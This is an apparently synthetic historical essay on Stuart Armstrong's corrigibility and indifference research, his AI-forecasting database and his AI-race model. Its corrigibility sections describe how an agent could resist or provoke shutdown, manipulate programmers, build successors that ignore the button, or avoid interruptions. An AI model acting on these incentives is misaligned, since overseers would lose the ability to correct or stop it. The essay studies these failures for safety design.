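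An agent that can predict the answer must then already believe it, so it has nothing to gain by avoiding the question. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics", after "conservation of expected evidence", the rule that nobody can expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. He credits that phrasing to a LessWrong post and notes that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published a closely related principle in 1984.

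The condition still misses one case. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right thing is whichever is harder to make, it will make only one, worth 1, so it has a reason to avoid the source. Yet cake and death each keep a probability of one half, so the equation holds. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact *h*:

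E(P(C(*u*) | *h*, *a*)) = P(C(*u*) | *h*)

If death turns out to be easy, an agent that has asked will give it a probability of 0. Under the stronger condition, an agent that hasn't asked must do the same. As far as Armstrong knew, nobody had published this condition before.

Most of this came from the forum. The post *Cake, or death!*, which was online by October 2012, has the formula, the example and the weaker condition, which it calls "conservation of expected correctness", but not the stronger one. Armstrong may have worked that out in June 2014, judging by the title of a post from that month, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*. A commenter on the 2012 post suggested another solution: let a "world" include what the programmer would say if the agent asked. The agent would then know the right answer even in worlds where it never asked. The paper doesn't take this up, but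 Armstrong used a similar idea in 2017.

### Compensation for changing values

Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that met his condition. On 19 June 2014 he posted a substitute, *Proper value learning through indifference*, which became the second half of the paper. In the post's example, a donor gives £10 a day to the charity AMF and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If somebody else gives £9 to AMF, the donor can give his £10 to Oxfam instead and, by his own estimate, just as much good gets done, because £10 to Oxfam is worth £1 to AMF and 9 + 1 = 10.

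The agent receives similar compensation. It is maximising *u* when a signal tells it to switch to *v*. As in 2010, a random event almost always lets the signal through but has a tiny chance of blocking it. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

U = *v* − E(*v* | *u* → *v*) + E(*u* | *u* → *u*)

where *u* → *v* means that the switch happens and *u* → *u* that it fails. The last term pays the agent what it would have expected if its values had stayed the same, and the middle term takes away what it expects to gain from the new ones.

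Suppose one plan gives an expected *u* of 10 without the switch and an expected *v* of 2 after it, while another gives 9 and 100. After the switch, the first plan is worth 2 − 2 + 10 = 10 and the second is worth 100 − 100 + 9 = 9. The agent chooses the first plan and gets 10 whether or not its values change, so it has no reason to bring the switch forward, prevent it, or steer it towards values that are easy to satisfy.

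The drawback is that an indifferent agent will sacrifice any amount of what it is about to value for a slight gain in what it values now. It also plans as if its values will never change. If it can collect 5 units of *u* today or 6 next week, it waits for the 6 even when it knows that its values will change tomorrow, and so it collects neither. Armstrong regards this behaviour as part of the design, though possibly an undesirable part.

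The comments on *Proper value learning through indifference* seem to have improved the paper. One reader noted that the formula follows from requiring that a change of utility function leave expected utility the same. Someone, evidently Armstrong, replied that he would probably emphasise this in a proper write-up, and the paper does mention it. Another reader simplified the compensation terms to the expected value of the current utility function, given that it never changes, and the paper includes a version of this too. When others worried that a saboteur could replace the agent's values, Armstrong answered that the agent would accept only changes made in the way its program specified and resist the rest.

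Armstrong had less success with the reader who had simplified the formula. That reader wanted the agent to treat human values as a fact to discover. In a sensible model, people say that something is bad because they don't want it, so an answer obtained by threats would be poor evidence of what they want. Armstrong objected that someone would have to define "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated". The reader replied that designers only had to point to one situation without pressure, not define pressure in general. The reader's approach seems better in the long term, but it requires an agent that already understands people well. Another commenter defended what he called "Armstrong's trick" for a "young AI", which might have only an input field for its values and be able to tamper with that field.

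### Five requirements for a shutdown button

On 18 October 2014 MIRI released a paper by its research team and Armstrong. In *New paper* (2014), MIRI said the paper described a new problem area, corrigibility. This paper and Armstrong's paper on value selection went to the same workshop in Austin in January 2015, and each cites the other.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control when it builds new systems or modifies itself. The paper argues that an agent that maximises a utility function has a reason, by default, to stop people from replacing that function, because it would usually get less of what it wants if they did. This is true even if the agent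 knows that they made a mistake and meant to give it another goal.

Soares and colleagues reject two easy remedies. Designers could leave the agent uncertain about its goals, but it may still resist changes to the rule it uses to resolve that uncertainty. If the rule is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, the agent may find out which drugs work best and then resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. Designers could also penalise deception, but the agent would then look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want an agent that never has an incentive to mislead people.

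To make the problem manageable, they reduce it to one button and three steps. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It has a utility function U<sub>N</sub> for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U<sub>S</sub>, for shutting down. The task is to combine them into a function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
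2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. If the agent gives up 1 unit of work to manipulate them, it can lower the probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9.

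| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Discourage the press | Encourage the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 55 | 18.1 | 90.9 |

If the reward is too low, the agent tries to keep the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent tries to get people to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove that both happen in general. In this example any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe, but if manipulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to 9.775 to 10.025. The reward would then have to almost exactly match the value of continuing, which changes whenever the agent has good or bad luck.

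They therefore use Armstrong's idea and let the reward adjust itself. If nobody presses the button, U is U<sub>N</sub>. If somebody does, U is U<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*), where *a* is the agent's first action and

*f*(*a*) = E(U<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*) − E(U<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*)

This has the same form as the compensation for changing values. The agent receives what it would have expected from continuing to work and gives up what it expects from shutting down. It shuts down after a press because *f* depends only on the first action and can't influence the second. It won't sacrifice any expected utility just to make a press more or less likely. Before it observes the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U<sub>N</sub> and believes that nobody will press the button.

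### How the method fails

That last result is also why the method fails. An agent certain that nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. In the paper's example, the agent writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose careful software, which stops the machines when someone presses the button, gives a U<sub>N</sub> of 10 and a U<sub>S</sub> of 50. Careless software, which ignores the button, saves a little time and gives 10.001 and −1,000. After a press, the careful version is worth 50 + (10 − 50) = 10. The careless version is worth −1,000 + (10.001 + 1,000) = 10.001, so the agent writes the careless version. The correction cancels the loss however dangerous the machines are, so the method doesn't meet requirement 4.

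Soares and colleagues add that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, but they don't explain how. In his paper for the same workshop, Armstrong says only that a small change to the method may resolve the failure.

The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E(U<sub>N</sub> | no press) is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. So it builds the arm, which breaks requirement 3. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads, which breaks requirement 2. If programmers tended to press the button after what the agent considered good news, it would have a reason to change the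 programmers.

The arm resembles the helper in the 2010 lottery objection. That objection failed because Armstrong's random event came after the press. Under his construction, the agent gains nothing from the arm, because once the coin has landed tails, it gets 0 whether or not the detonator works. *Corrigibility* applies indifference to the press itself, which the agent can influence, so Armstrong's answer no longer works. Soares and colleagues do not discuss the earlier exchange. They suggest that the agent might reason about what an action would cause instead of what it would be evidence for, and leave the details to later work.

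They think the problem with the machines is harder, because the compensation that causes it is the core of the method. They also doubt that requirements 4 and 5 are compatible. An agent has to spend some effort on keeping its button working, but nobody has said how much. If told to put this above everything else, it might spend all its resources checking the button. The meaning of "shut down" is also unclear if the agent is halfway through putting up a building and stopping the machines at once would endanger people nearby.

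The joint paper therefore mainly added a clear statement of the problem and a proof that the method Armstrong brought from Oxford doesn't solve it. To his credit, Armstrong co-wrote that proof.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

In 2010 LessWrong readers had asked what Armstrong could filter if an AI had no utility function that people could find and edit. Many learning systems have no such function. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and learns which actions earn the most reward. Its designers choose the rewards, but what it learns from them depends on its experience, including how often people stop it.

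*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, a trip is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. By switching it off to keep it dry, the operators have unintentionally changed its task.

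Orseau and Armstrong first treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its environment. When an operator presses the button, the agent follows another policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as standing still. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns.

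Q-learning estimates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action available next. Sarsa makes the same calculation with the action the agent actually takes next. In symbols, after a reward *r* and a move to state *s*′, each algorithm shifts its old estimate towards one of these targets:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × max<sub>a′</sub> Q(*s*′, *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the next action taken

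Here Q is the table of current estimates, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the best action in the next state is worth 10, standing still there is worth 0, *r* is 0 and γ is 0.9. Q-learning's estimate converges to 0.9 × 10 = 9 however often people stop the agent. If they stop it half the time, Sarsa's estimate converges to the average of 9 and 0, which is 4.5. If another route is worth 6, the Sarsa agent learns to take it, avoiding the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, draws *a*′ from the agent's own policy even when an operator imposes a different action, so the interruption no longer lowers the estimate.

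The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if an interruption always works in the same places. So after a press, the agent obeys with a probability that approaches 1 over time but doesn't reach it. One schedule in the paper lets the agent ignore the button with probability *c*/log *t* at step *t*, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the probability of ignoring it is still about 7% after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but leaves the agent fewer chances to explore. Orseau and Armstrong list a faster schedule among their open questions.

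*Safely Interruptible Agents* also extends its result to an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, although no computer could run the agent itself. The paper offers this agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. The counterexample is limited because the guarantee concerns long-run behaviour and assumes that the designers have already chosen the correct reward. In *Corrigibility*, the programmers need the shutdown button because they may have got U<sub>N</sub> wrong. An interrupted Q-learner returns to the same task afterwards, and the proof does not cover machines that it might build.

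MIRI's *New paper* (2016) called the result "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility, which is fair. Orseau and Armstrong credit Armstrong with a first attempt at the problem through "compensatory rewards". Their citation for this attempt mistakenly gives the title of the 2010 report with the year and workshop of the 2015 paper. They want the agent to prepare for interruptions announced in advance, such as every night at two, by leaving its work in good order. They think this may need a completely different solution, since an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare.

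### The 2017 stocktaking

By then, the two lines of work were merging on the forum. In the June 2016 post *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, an AI learns its values from the answers people give it. A hundred people called Harry will say "cake" and one called Gertrude will say "death". The AI has a reason to find Gertrude because death is easier to produce.

In December 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke (evidently his co-author on the Oracle paper, despite the different spelling) collected the methods in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. The paper's example is a robot at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to people it takes for adults, and later it serves drinks at the bar. It loses 1 point for asking someone for ID, and 1 if a human check, which happens 1% of the time, finds a mistake. It gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and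 loses 1 for each it serves to someone without. Half the guests are adults, and judging a guest's age by looks is right two times in three.

If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, it averages about 0.50 per guest. If it gives them to everybody, it averages 0.99, so it gives everybody a wristband and serves the children too. The wristbands were supposed to mark the guests it should serve, but the robot decides who gets one. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if the agent can't affect its probability, and most of their methods replace an event that the agent can influence with an unriggable one.

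| Goal | Method | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reward depend on an event | Compound reward | Use only events that the robot cannot influence |
| | Policy counterfactual | Ask whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID |
| | Causal counterfactual | Count drinks only for guests whose ID a human has checked |
| Make the agent ignore a possibility | Effective disbelief | Give a constant reward whenever no human checks ID |
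| Change the agent's goal smoothly | Corrective reward | Compensate the robot when it moves from the door to the bar |

The policy counterfactual resembles the 2012 commenter's suggestion about what the programmer would say if asked. The causal counterfactual works like the counterfactual Oracle. Both methods stop the robot from giving wristbands to people it takes for children. They don't make it better at recognizing children, so about a third of the children still get a drink.

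For effective disbelief, the reward is a constant if an event Z happens and R if it doesn't. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then behaves as if Z were impossible. Readers had made much the same point about the 2010 filter, but the theorem adds the condition that Z must be unriggable. The condition fails if the agent can build an arm to press its own shutdown button. The theorem therefore shows where the construction in *Corrigibility* goes wrong, but doesn't repair it.

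The corrective reward is the 2015 compensation expressed in terms of reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction from its own program. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent has a small reason to keep the correction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke present the methods as useful even when nobody fully understands the agent's reward, which had been the attraction of indifference since 2010. But the designers still need an accurate model of the agent's world and have to find suitable unriggable events in it. They end by hoping that others will get from indifference to corrigibility, where the agent actively helps people to correct it.

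Later researchers still use the 2015 definition. In *Human Control*, published at the same conference as Orseau and Armstrong's paper, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without influencing that person inappropriately. At a workshop in Singapore in January 2026, Nayebi (2026) defined corrigibility by paraphrasing the five requirements from *Corrigibility*, starting with an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses the button.

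## Did work on AI forecasts and AI races follow the same route?

Armstrong's papers on indifference and reduced impact are about designing safe agents. Between 2012 and 2014 he also studied how well people predict when AI will arrive and what happens if several teams race to build it. His forecasting results appeared on LessWrong three months before the first paper came out, but forum readers saw a longer article on the same subject only after its submission. The race model apparently had no forum draft, and LessWrong discussed it only after FHI had released a finished report.

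### A database of predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, which Sotala then sorted. Many gave no date, and some were philosophical claims, for example that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Armstrong could extract a date for human-level AI (a machine about as capable as a person at intellectual work) from 95 of them. He posted the results in *AI timeline predictions* on 17 August 2012 and released the spreadsheet five days later.

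Few people had named a single year, so Armstrong had to choose one for each prediction. He explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, so "2030 to 2045" would become 2037. When someone gave a year by which AI was 50% likely, Armstrong used that year, and for a survey he used the median expert's prediction. If someone had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date without correcting it. Other cases needed judgement, such as "within thirty years", written in 2000, which gives 2030 if it names a deadline but 2015 if it describes a range.

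He also released a copy without his own estimates and invited readers to make theirs. He asked them to set their rules beforehand and to report their results even if they matched his. One of the 95 predictions was his own, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He classed it as a non-expert prediction and said he no longer stood by it.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) came out that November in a Czech conference volume. It begins with psychological research on when experts judge well. They do better when a task repeats, when it can be broken into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts the first human-level AI has almost none of these advantages. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is a known kind of work, and managers can estimate how long it will take. Insight is harder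 to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. People who derive a date for AI from the growth of computer speed assume that only grind remains, often without arguing for it.

The data seemed to confirm that the predictions were poor, since they were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations. One, the "Maes-Garreau law", holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. For the forum post, Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 37 predictions, and six of them (16%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. For the paper he could do this for 55, and twelve (22%) fell that close. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law, though they didn't say how many to expect by chance. If the dates were spread evenly from thirty years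 before each expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would fall within five years of it, so these results give the law little support.

Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed looked much the same. The two concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those already known to be wrong.

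### What forum readers added

A reader of the August post suggested separating people who had chosen to publish a prediction from survey respondents, because someone who thinks AI is near has more reason to talk about it. Later work supports this. MIRI noted that in a 1973 survey, which was less affected by this kind of selection than most, the most common answer for adult human-level AI was more than 50 years, or after 2023. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, also concludes that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and to get their predictions published.

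Another reader decided to treat all the predictions as noise and not base decisions on them. Someone replied that people who distrust experts usually end up trusting their own guess, and that the right response was to allow for a wider range of dates, both earlier and later. The paper ends with similar advice. Armstrong followed it when he told a journalist in 2013 that AI was likely within the next five to 80 years.

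Armstrong and Sotala thank the LessWrong community and cite one LessWrong post, which Armstrong had published on 30 August. It describes a way to test a forecasting model by imagining a slightly different history and asking whether the model would still hold. Hanson, for example, had predicted the next economic revolution from the dates of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. But a different climate could have delayed farming, and Europe might have had less coal. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is harder to upset as long as there is a market economy and no great catastrophe.

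Armstrong presented the results at the Singularity Summit that year in his talk *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). In December he spoke on the same subject in Oxford, and his talk is among the recordings in *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*. By then, forum readers and audiences at a Czech conference, in America and in Oxford had all had a chance to object.

### The five case studies

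Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a colleague at FHI, next examined five famous AI predictions in detail. Armstrong posted the five studies on LessWrong in mid-March 2013. In *AI prediction case study 1*, he told readers that deadlines had prevented "the ideal procedure of first presenting it here and getting feedback". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) contains the final version of the studies.

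The article's study of the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 meeting that gave AI its name, is almost word for word the same as the post's, although there was time to change it after readers commented. The journal received Armstrong and colleagues' manuscript on 28 March 2013, about two weeks after the posts, accepted it on 25 April, and put the article online exactly a year after that. One reader had suggested comparing the Dartmouth organisers' proposal with industrial projects that fix their scope, staff and schedule in advance, such as Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer project. Another thought the organisers had overlooked how much of their problem belonged to statistics, which is hard. The article's account of Dartmouth includes neither idea.

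The Dartmouth organisers proposed to make significant progress on language, abstract concepts and self-improvement in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the organisers were the best experts available and had a well-organised plan, so an observer in 1955 would have had good reason to believe them. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, predicted that the field would keep running into unexpected difficulties. He was largely right, though he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limits. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could still write that nobody had completed any of the proposed tasks, but programs now use language fluently.

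The study of predictions by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future, has the most data. Nine volunteers judged 172 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, in random order, and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and they could not classify the rest. One volunteer made 172 of these judgements, but weighting the volunteers equally changed the results by only about one percentage point.

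Kurzweil was right about 42% of the time, which Armstrong and colleagues found impressive for such specific claims. Assessments that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%), so Armstrong and colleagues trusted his model of steadily improving computers more than his personal judgement. This study drew more on LessWrong than the other four did. Its footnotes cite the forum for an earlier assessment, the instructions to the volunteers and the detailed results.

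Much depends on interpretation in the other two studies. John Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment meant to show that a program can behave intelligently without understanding anything. Armstrong and colleagues draw from it the prediction that a team using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one using ordinary programming. Today's neural networks loosely imitate brain cells but run on ordinary digital chips, so it is hard to say whether they confirm this. In the last study, Armstrong and colleagues divide Steve Omohundro's argument about "AI drives" into two claims. They accept that an AI with almost any goal could come to protect itself and seek resources, but not that it very probably would.

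The article's three-name byline is slightly misleading about the collaboration. MIRI announced the article as work Sotala had contributed to while on its staff. But when Armstrong posted *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* in April 2014, a co-author, evidently Sotala, replied that he had done little of the writing and was listed mostly because he had helped classify the predictions. Armstrong remembered many useful conversations about the data.

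### The mistake about experts

The finding that experts do no better than amateurs probably rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a project that studies how and when AI may develop. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a label, "expert authority", for how someone had reached a prediction, which apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. The label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had given for experts and non-experts. Both agreed that they had probably mistaken this label for one that marked experts.

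An AI researcher who argued from a model had therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups because the database contained several of their predictions. Grace could not reclassify everyone, but Armstrong supplied new figures for four groups:

| Group | Predict AI in 10–25 years | Predict AI in more than 75 years |
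|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with researchers trying to build a general AI twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect one in 10 to 25 years. But Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If those are the sizes, one prediction in the smallest group changes its figure by more than 12 percentage points. There are enough predictions to show that the old result was wrong, but too few to establish a new one.

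Forum readers had come close to finding the mistake in November 2012. Under the announcement *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, one of them called the criticism of experts the weakest part of the paper and wondered whether non-experts were following the experts. Someone who had worked on the data, evidently Sotala again, remembered that many non-experts had done so. Armstrong was surprised and promised to bear it in mind. Nobody in the discussion seems to have checked the spreadsheet, although it had been public for three months. The 2014 article then repeated the claim, adding that expert dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and non-expert dates 27, and the journal's referees did not catch the mistake. It was found because Armstrong had published the data and Grace needed them for other work.

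The faulty column doesn't affect the theoretical argument about missing feedback, the test of the Maes-Garreau law, or the finding that forecasters tend to put AI about twenty years ahead. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, describes a chart in which Grace combined a cleaned-up version of the database with surveys. Many of the dates in the chart lay between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts is more lenient than Armstrong and Sotala were, and considers AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative. This view is hard to test in 2026, because predictions made in 2012 that put AI 15 to 25 years away refer to dates between 2027 and 2037.

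### A model of the race to build AI

In October 2013 FHI published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page report on how competition might affect safety. Its acknowledgements name only Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh, not LessWrong. MIRI also announced the report, because Shulman had contributed to it while a research fellow there. The journal version appeared in 2016.

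In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Three quantities matter:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's value is random, with every number between 0 and µ equally likely.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds another's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

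Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Since dropping all precautions raises a team's *c* − *s* by only 1, µ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, a reckless team will rarely overtake a more skilled one, but if µ is 0.1, it nearly always can.

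Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They calculate it for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

If neither team knows anything, each takes full precautions. A team that lowered *s* from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning by about 0.01/2 = 0.005, and winning instead of losing is worth 1 to it. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins would now carry a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The team gains nothing, so the risk of disaster stays at zero. In general, *s* is µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

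If each team knows its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Here *s* = *x*/2, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, and one with 1.6 chooses 0.8. The weak team's precautions matter only if it wins, which is unlikely because its rival would have to be even weaker, so it gives up little by dropping them. The strong team will probably win anyway and has more to lose. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk of disaster is 1/3.

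If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1. Suppose the capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4. Since *e* is 1, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success and is willing to drop every precaution to score 1.4. To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If the second team's capability were 0.4, the leader could take full precautions. The average risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

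The most capable team wins in all three cases, so information affects only how much safety the winner gives up. A team that does not know it is behind has no special reason to gamble, and a leader that does not know its rival is close has no special reason to respond. The formulas give these risks for other values:

| Teams | *e* | µ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
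|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Less enmity and a larger role for skill reduce the risk, and ignorance is always safest. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the third row, it is better for teams to know everything than to know only their own capability. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

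Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and favouring kinds of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They are more cautious about secrecy, which may lower the risk in the model but in practice would make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

### Objections to the race model

When the report came out, a LessWrong commenter complained that it counted what teams gain by skimping on safety but not what they lose in reputation. He suspected that people worried about AI had chosen the factors that gave the most alarming result. Others replied that companies and governments can protect their reputations by hiding what they do. Reputation could restrain a team whose customers can see its precautions, but it can't do much after a disaster, which in this model leaves everybody with nothing.

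More objections appeared around May 2017 in the thread *ai arms race*. One was that the term doesn't fit, because in an arms race each side tries to stay stronger than the other, while these teams only want to finish first. A reader replied that companies already profit from having the best AI at each stage, so staying ahead matters throughout.

Another commenter asked what in the model was specific to AI, since it seemed to fit dangerous biotechnology or nuclear weapons just as well. Armstrong at first answered that the winner of an AI race wins everything and that everyone loses if the AI is unsafe. The commenter pointed out that the other teams still get 1 − *e*. Armstrong then admitted that the model fits many problems, though he suspected that AI fits it more naturally than most. The report itself presents the model as relevant to other technological races.

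A third objection is a more serious problem for the surprising result. Each team in the model chooses its level of safety once, but a real laboratory might take far more precautions if its leaders came to believe that their current work was dangerous. Knowing about its own progress could then make it safer. In 2013 a reader asked what would happen over several rounds, in which each team's choices revealed something about what it knew. Armstrong and colleagues mention such a process in a footnote but do not analyse it. Their result therefore holds for a single decision and is not a general argument for keeping laboratories ignorant.

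The model supports mergers, and one reader inferred that people should hope for a monopoly on AI. But the model's risk of disaster covers only accidents, so it can't be used to compare the benefit of merging with the harm a monopolist might do with an AI that works.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI research was close to the case without information, because teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true in 2026, because leading companies publish test results for each new model, which gives each a fair idea of its own position and its rivals'. Knowing this much is the most dangerous case in the model if enmity is high. But these companies release one system after another and no single winner has ended the race, so they can revise their precautions between releases. This makes the objection about repeated decisions more important.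 The basic point, that a close race gives the leader a reason to skimp on safety, still doesn't depend on the exact formulas.

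## Which conferences and journals took these papers?

Around 2012, researchers who wrote about controlling very intelligent machines had few obvious places to publish. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014) notes that nearly all AI research at the time concerned specialised technology, and that the researchers often didn't use the term "AI". Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI and at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, ran the conferences and special issues through which FHI published a good part of its work on AI. Armstrong's papers appeared at the large mainstream AI conferences only in 2015 and 2016.

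### Before 2012

The yearly conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is for researchers who want to build machines at least as capable as people. It accepted papers on the consequences of such machines from its first meeting in 2008. *AI risk bibliography (draft)* lists one from that year by J. Storrs Hall. It also lists Hall's article on self-improving AI, which *Minds and Machines* published in 2007, five years before FHI's Oracle article.

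*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard 2012) cites two papers by Mark Waser from the 2010 and 2011 AGI meetings. In the title of the later one, Waser calls his proposal "Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than 'Friendly AI'", so the organisers evidently accepted work by people who disagreed with Yudkowsky. Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, on agents that learn their goals, also appeared at AGI-11. He published again at AGI-12, and that same winter he was helping FHI run a conference. *Three new papers on AI risk* lists his AGI-12 paper among the peer-reviewed work of the Singularity Institute's research associates.

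Philosophers met separately, at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki. Armstrong presented the short version of his work on Oracles there. Müller also edited a 2012 issue of *Minds and Machines* on the philosophy of AI, which included Bostrom's article on intelligence and goals and one by Dreyfus on "first step fallacies", his name for mistaking early progress in AI for progress towards its final goal. The full Oracle article came out later that year in a regular issue of the journal, so another editor presumably handled it.

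### AGI-Impacts

AGI-12 opened in Oxford on 8 December 2012. FHI held its own meeting, the conference on the Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-Impacts), at St Anne's College on the 10th and 11th. According to *AGI-12 / AGI-Impact*, ILLC's announcement to logicians, AGI-12 was for theory and reports on current systems, while AGI-Impacts was for the risks, benefits and social effects.

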